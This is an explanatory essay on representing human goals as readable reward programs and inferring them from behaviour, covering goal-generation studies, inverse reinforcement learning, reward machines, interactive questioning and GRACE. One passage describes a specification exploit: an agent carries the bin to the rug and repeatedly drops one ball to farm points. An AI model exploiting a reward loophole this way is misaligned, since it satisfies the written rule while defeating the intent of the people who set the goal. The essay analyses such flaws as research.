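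This work does little to challenge the idea that goals are reward functions. Davidson and colleagues call the program's output "reward", and Abel and Ho describe the approach as "resonant with Sutton's reward hypothesis", with added structure. The work does more to challenge the habit of treating a goal as something a designer supplies in advance, since the participants each made up a new one after a short look around a room. But once play starts, a goal program is as fixed as any other reward function. When participants revised their games, the researchers analysed only the revised versions, so the model does not describe how a goal changes.

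People may also turn elaborate goals into simpler reward functions as they practise. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) had people learn by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. The feedback was points in some blocks and, in others, an abstract image that had been labelled "goal" or "nongoal" at the start of the trial.

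In the first experiment (54 people), accuracy fell as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four, even though only one mattered on any trial. The images might have interfered with one another in memory, so the second experiment (51 people) used the same number in every block. In some blocks a single feature, such as colour, separated the goal images from the rest, while in others people needed to combine shape, colour and fill. They learned better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold a goal in working memory, then compress it into a simple rule such as "all goal images are purple" and store the rule in long-term memory. This, they suggest, frees capacity for learning.

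This is indirect evidence, because the experiments measured how well people learned and how fast they responded, not what they had stored. The goals were also much simpler than the bedroom games, since people could recognize success from one look at an image. Still, the results suggest that programs and simple reward rules can be compatible accounts of human goals. Someone might begin with a detailed description of a new game and, after fifty throws, rely on something closer to a simple rule that getting the ball in the bin is good.

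### Readable goals can still be wrong

NYU's *AI generates playful, human-like games*, a short summary of the research, mentions "potentially improving AI alignment with human intentions". The journal article does not discuss alignment, and its closest remark is about the hope to "endow machines with human-like goal concepts and capabilities". An argument that goal programs could help with alignment would probably start by noting that people can read a goal program, edit it and run it on examples before any agent pursues the goal.

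In one of the generated games, the player puts a hexagonal bin near the north wall, throws golf balls into it, and stacks blocks in a particular arrangement. The score is the number of correctly stacked blocks minus four times the number of golf balls that come to rest in the bin.

| What the player does | Score as written | Score with the minus changed to a plus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
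| Three correct stacks, no golf balls | 3 | 3 |
| Three correct stacks, two golf balls | −5 | 11 |
| No stacks, five golf balls | −20 | 20 |

A player who follows the game's description scores lower than one who does nothing. The best strategy is to stack blocks and leave the golf balls alone. A reader can see the flaw in the scoring rule and fix it by changing one symbol. The fitness function did not detect the problem, and gave the game 36.07, almost the same as the 36.15 it gave a throwing game created by a participant.

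Such errors would be hard to rule out automatically, because subtracting points often makes sense. For example, one participant took points away for throws, which makes accuracy matter. The golf balls are a problem because nothing in the game gives the player a reason to risk throwing them.

Other mistakes are much harder to spot. `throwInBin` looks fine, but it accepts a ball dropped from the edge of the rug, and it has no setup condition to keep the bin in place. An agent could carry the bin to the rug and repeatedly drop the same ball into it, earning a point each time under `(count throwInBin)`. A person would probably not consider this playing the game. The code is readable, but a reader has to think of the exploit to notice the missing condition. Running the program on recorded human play would not help much either, since people mostly throw the ball.

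Davidson and colleagues suggest using language models to replace the hand translation of participants' games into programs, and cite *Eureka*, a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues in which a language model writes reward functions. This would save labour, but it would not make vague instructions clear. Because the programs run, a model could handle a vague rule, like losing a point "every 5 throws", by writing a program for each reading, running both on the same trace and asking which score is right. That question is easier to answer than one about code.

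Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to write some goals as programs, such as "I want to do well in school." Subjective goals are also difficult, because two people may understand the same words differently. For both kinds of goal, Davidson and colleagues suggest replacing the single program with a probability distribution over programs, or using programs with random elements.

A distribution over programs can represent uncertainty about what someone meant, but an agent still has to decide how to act on it. Suppose one program for "do well in school" returns the student's average mark out of 100, another returns 1 if the student passes every course and 0 otherwise, and each has a probability of one half. Plan X leads to an average mark of 80 with one failed course, and plan Y leads to an average of 70 with none. If the agent averages the two programs' scores, X gets 40 and Y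 gets 35.5, so it chooses X. If the marks run from 0 to 1 instead, X gets 0.4 and Y gets 0.85, so it chooses Y. Rescaling the marks reverses the decision even though it doesn't change either program's goal. The agent could instead keep the programs separate and look for evidence about which one the student meant, but this only works if one of them is close to right.

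## Can goal programs be inferred from what people do?

Davidson and colleagues suggest at the end of their journal article that goal programs could help machines infer people's goals from their behaviour. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate reward with a neural network, which people can't read as a description of a goal and which can struggle to generalize. Bayesian models of how people understand one another represent goals explicitly, but they have mostly chosen from a short, fixed list, such as a few locations someone might be heading for. If the hypotheses were goal programs, the inferred goal would be code that a person could read and correct, and the possible goals would include everything the grammar allows.

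In the follow-up study, Davidson and colleagues tried a small version of this idea. They replaced the bedroom with a two-dimensional game similar to *Angry Birds*, in which the player chooses the power and angle at which to launch a ball into a level with bins, conveyor belts, portals and other objects. Each attempt involves only one decision, so a computer can simulate every possible shot, which would be infeasible for a game in the bedroom.

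### 394 goals for one ball

The 107 participants who submitted goals each saw up to five levels, some in a version with fewer objects. On each level they explored for at least 30 seconds, described a goal, assigned points to different outcomes and predicted how difficult the goal would be. Goals had to be objectively measurable and reasonably achievable. Participants then recorded at least six attempts, scored each one themselves and rated the difficulty again. After the researchers removed 20 people who made no meaningful effort to follow the instructions, and allowed for some technical faults, they had 394 goals.

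A version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash language model drafted the programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them. These programs can be checked better than those in the bedroom study, because comparing their scores with the participants' own can reveal a wrong scoring rule as well as a wrong condition. The paper does not report how often the scores matched.

Playing seems to have taught people how hard their goals were. The researchers measured how far the score falls, on average, when the best shot's angle changes by up to two degrees and its power by up to two percentage points. This measure correlated with the difficulty ratings people gave after playing (r = 0.22), but not with the difficulty they had predicted. People scored lower on goals that left less room for error (r = −0.52), so a method that infers goals from these attempts has to allow for many misses.

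### From six shots to a goal

The inference task was multiple choice. Given several goals that people had created for the same level, and one creator's attempts, the method had to pick that creator's goal. It works as follows:

1. Run each candidate program on all 36,000 possible shots (100 powers times 360 angles) and record the scores.
2. Normalize the scores, to show how good each shot is compared with the others.
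3. Smooth them, so that a shot gets some credit for being close to a good one.
4. Turn the smoothed values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes better shots more likely without ruling out bad ones.
5. Multiply the probabilities of the shots the person actually took, and choose the goal with the largest product.

In symbols, with $A_g(d)$ for the smoothed value of shot $d$ under goal $g$:

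$$P(d \mid g) = \frac{e^{A_g(d)/T}}{\sum_{d'} e^{A_g(d')/T}} \qquad\qquad \hat{g} = \arg\max_g \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P(d_j \mid g)$$

The first sum runs over all 36,000 shots, and the second over the $M$ recorded attempts. Adding logarithms gives the same best candidate as multiplying probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how reliably the player is assumed to choose good shots. The best-fitting temperature was 1.243, which makes a shot about 2.2 times as likely as one whose value is one unit lower. The fitted smoothing was narrow. A neighbour one step away counts 58% as much as the shot itself, and a neighbour three steps away counts less than 1% as much.

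Davidson and colleagues used 354 of the goals, leaving out those with fewer than six attempts or fewer than two non-zero scores. For each of the ten level versions and each number of candidates from two to eight, they drew 200 random sets of goals and tested the method on every goal in each set. Accuracy was above chance for every number of candidates. With four candidates, it was also above chance in every level version.

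This shows that people's play tends to fit their own program better than another person's, a comparison the bedroom study lacked. The evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers had used the same attempts to check the translations. Each level version also has only about 35 goals, so the thousands of trials reuse the same goals many times.

The fit was modest. On 53 goals held out from the fitting, the average loss (the negative log probability of a demonstrated shot) was 9.609. Treating all 36,000 shots as equally likely would give a loss of ln 36,000, or about 10.49. Assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms, a demonstrated shot was typically about 2.4 times as likely under the model as under uniform guessing. Six such shots together would be about 200 times as likely. But inferring the right goal requires distinguishing it from other people's goals, which can be similar.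 In the paper's example with four candidates, all four award points for getting the ball into a bin or crate.

The method also assumes that people always try for the best score. One of those four goals subtracts 5 points for hitting a portal. If its creator hit the portal on purpose to demonstrate the penalty, the method would count that shot as evidence against the right goal. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also left two other parts of the task for later. They treated all the candidates as equally probable beforehand, and they did not search for the program because the right one was always on the list.

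### When two goals fit the same behaviour

Another participant described a goal as landing in the bin via both portals, but the scoring form lists only "land in bin", for 5 points. Suppose all six of this person's shots go through both portals and into the bin. A program that requires the portals and one that doesn't would both give every shot full marks.

The six shots may still favour one of them. Say that 400 of the 36,000 shots land in the bin and 100 of those use both portals. If the player chooses at random among the shots that succeed, each demonstrated shot has probability 1/400 under the broad goal and 1/100 under the narrow one. After six shots the narrow goal fits 4⁶, or 4,096, times better, because someone who only cared about the bin would probably have missed the portals at least once. (This is too generous, since a person who finds one shot that works may simply repeat it.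 The method treats the attempts as independent, so it would count one discovery six times.)

If a wall blocked every direct route, all 400 successful shots would use both portals. The two programs would then agree about every possible shot, and no number of demonstrations on that level could distinguish them. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence cannot single out one goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in this field, several reward functions usually fit even an infinite amount of data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the problem using a function $f$ that maps each reward $R$ to the behaviour it produces. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, a method that relies on $f$ cannot distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$.

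The ambiguity is harmless if the machine plays only the walled level, where it will do equally well with either goal. It matters once the machine moves to a level with a direct route, where it might take an easy shot that the participant would not count. Watching the same person play that second level could show which goal they have. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how combining different kinds of data, or behaviour from several tasks, can remove some of the ambiguity.

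When a goal depends on history, the observer also has to infer which parts of that history affect the reward. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) proved that an algorithm can recover a reward machine from optimal behaviour, but only up to "policy equivalence", meaning that the recovered machine leads to the same behaviour as the true one in that environment. The proof requires a limit on the machine's size and a long enough record of what the agent would do after each sequence of events. For a task of patrolling four rooms in order, the algorithm recovered the true machine apart from the names of its nodes.

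In another, harder task, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Allowing up to four nodes, Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. The robot acted at random both after succeeding and after getting permanently stuck, so its behaviour gave no reason to distinguish success from failure. With a limit of three nodes, only one machine fitted, again apart from differences in names. But the true machine has four nodes, so the simplest machine that explained the behaviour did not represent the actual goal.

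These results also assume that the observer already knows which events matter, such as entering a room. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop that assumption in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their method learns the events together with the machine and requests longer stretches of behaviour where those would help. They demonstrate it on small grid worlds. Inferring the programs for the ball game is easier, because the researchers supplied predicates for conditions such as a ball being in a bin.

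### Priors, misses and questions

A prior, the probability of each goal before anyone acts, would help to choose between goals that fit equally well. If plain bin goals are 20 times as common as goals that require both portals, the narrow goal's 4,096-to-1 advantage in the first example shrinks to about 205 to 1. On the walled level, only the prior distinguishes the two goals, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 for the plain goal however often the person plays. Those odds are reasonable for people in general, but they favor the wrong goal for a person who did care about the portals.

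Davidson and colleagues suggest learning a prior from their dataset and using generative models such as the Goal Program Generator. The generator isn't ready for this use because its archive keeps one game of each kind, so it doesn't show how common each kind is. The fitness function could provide relative probabilities, for instance by making each program's probability proportional to $e^{f(g)}$. But the flawed golf-ball game scores almost as high as a participant's throwing game, so the participant's game would be only about 1.1 times as probable.

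Missed shots are also evidence of a person's goal. Someone who keeps trying a difficult shot through the portals when an easy direct one is available probably cares about the portals. The scores that participants award are even more useful. If the ball goes straight into the bin and the participant awards it 0 points, the goal isn't simply to get the ball into the bin. The dataset includes these scores, but the inference method uses only the power and angle of each shot.

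The machine could also ask the person about the goal. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) study how to choose questions to recover an ordinary computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so their algorithm repeatedly picks the input whose output is expected to be most informative. For a goal program, the input would be a shot and the output its score, so the machine could ask, "How many points for a ball that goes straight into the bin?"

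They prove a limit on the number of questions. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the right answer, counting programs that agree on all the test inputs as one answer, and suppose every reply is guaranteed to provide at least $\gamma$ bits of information. If $p$ is at most one half, the algorithm stops after at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \log_2 \frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

questions. With $p$ = 1/1,000 and one bit per reply, that is 9. If the algorithm can already predict each reply with 90% confidence, the guaranteed information falls to 0.15 bits and the limit rises to 59. Stopping doesn't guarantee the right answer, either. The algorithm stops once one answer has more than half the probability, and it can settle on a wrong one that was more probable at the start and agrees with every reply so far. People with unusual goals are the most exposed to this error.

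On the CodeARC benchmark, the algorithm was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model working alone and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. Chan and Cotterell found that the language model's poorly calibrated prior limited accuracy. Their setup also assumes that every reply is correct, but a person inventing a game might not have decided yet whether a direct shot counts.

### Writing the reward code from demonstrations

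People wrote every candidate goal for the ball game in advance, but in *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) a language model writes the candidates. The model receives states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and writes Python functions that should give the expert states higher rewards. An evolutionary search keeps the functions that best separate the two groups, gives the model the examples they get wrong and prompts it for improved versions. In some tests, an agent then trains on the best function, and its behaviour provides new negative examples for another round.

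The main test used BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as finding a ball or opening doors. GRACE had eight expert demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000. GAIL is an older method that trains a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's. The table shows how often agents succeeded after training on each method's reward.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
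| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Place an object between others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 95% | 92% | 31% |

These results are strong for so few demonstrations, but the matching-door task shows that a reward function can sort the recorded examples correctly and still be a poor one to maximize. Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE's rewards separated expert from negative states perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks, yet agents trained with its reward on the matching-door task succeeded less than half as often as agents trained with the true reward.

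GRACE did less well when the state was a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, it earned average returns of 5,809 and 5,921 with two language models, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. GRACE also recovered rewards for three tasks in an Android clock app from 8 to 12 human demonstrations each. The negative examples for these tasks came largely from other apps, so they were much easier to tell apart from success than near misses would be.

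GRACE solves a different problem from the one that goal programs raise. Its functions take one state at a time, so they have the same trouble with `throwInBin` that a Markov reward has. Random behaviour is also an easy contrast. It would help rule out "hit the wall", but few random shots would land in the bin, so they would hardly help decide whether the portals matter.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to write programs from observed behaviour, and weights them by how well they predict each action. The method, ROTE, predicted people's moves in a grid world about as well as other people did. But its programs describe what someone does, such as patrolling or carrying toys to chairs, and not what would count as success. A program for the ball game might be "shoot at 40 degrees with 60% power", which would predict the player's shots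 very well but would fail if someone moved the bin.

### From a game's goal to a person's values

None of these experiments was designed to learn a person's values. The participants in the ball game had just invented one goal, knew they were demonstrating it and had written down its scoring rules, so the researchers could check the method's choice against those rules. In ordinary life, people pursue several goals at once, act out of habit and do things they later regret, and nobody has a correct program for what they value to check the method's choice against.

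A game's goal also doesn't specify how much the game matters to the player. A log of Gareth Wild's parking might be enough to infer that he wanted to use every space, since few other goals would explain it. But the log would not show whether he would have given up a space to a driver in a hurry, unless it included such a case.
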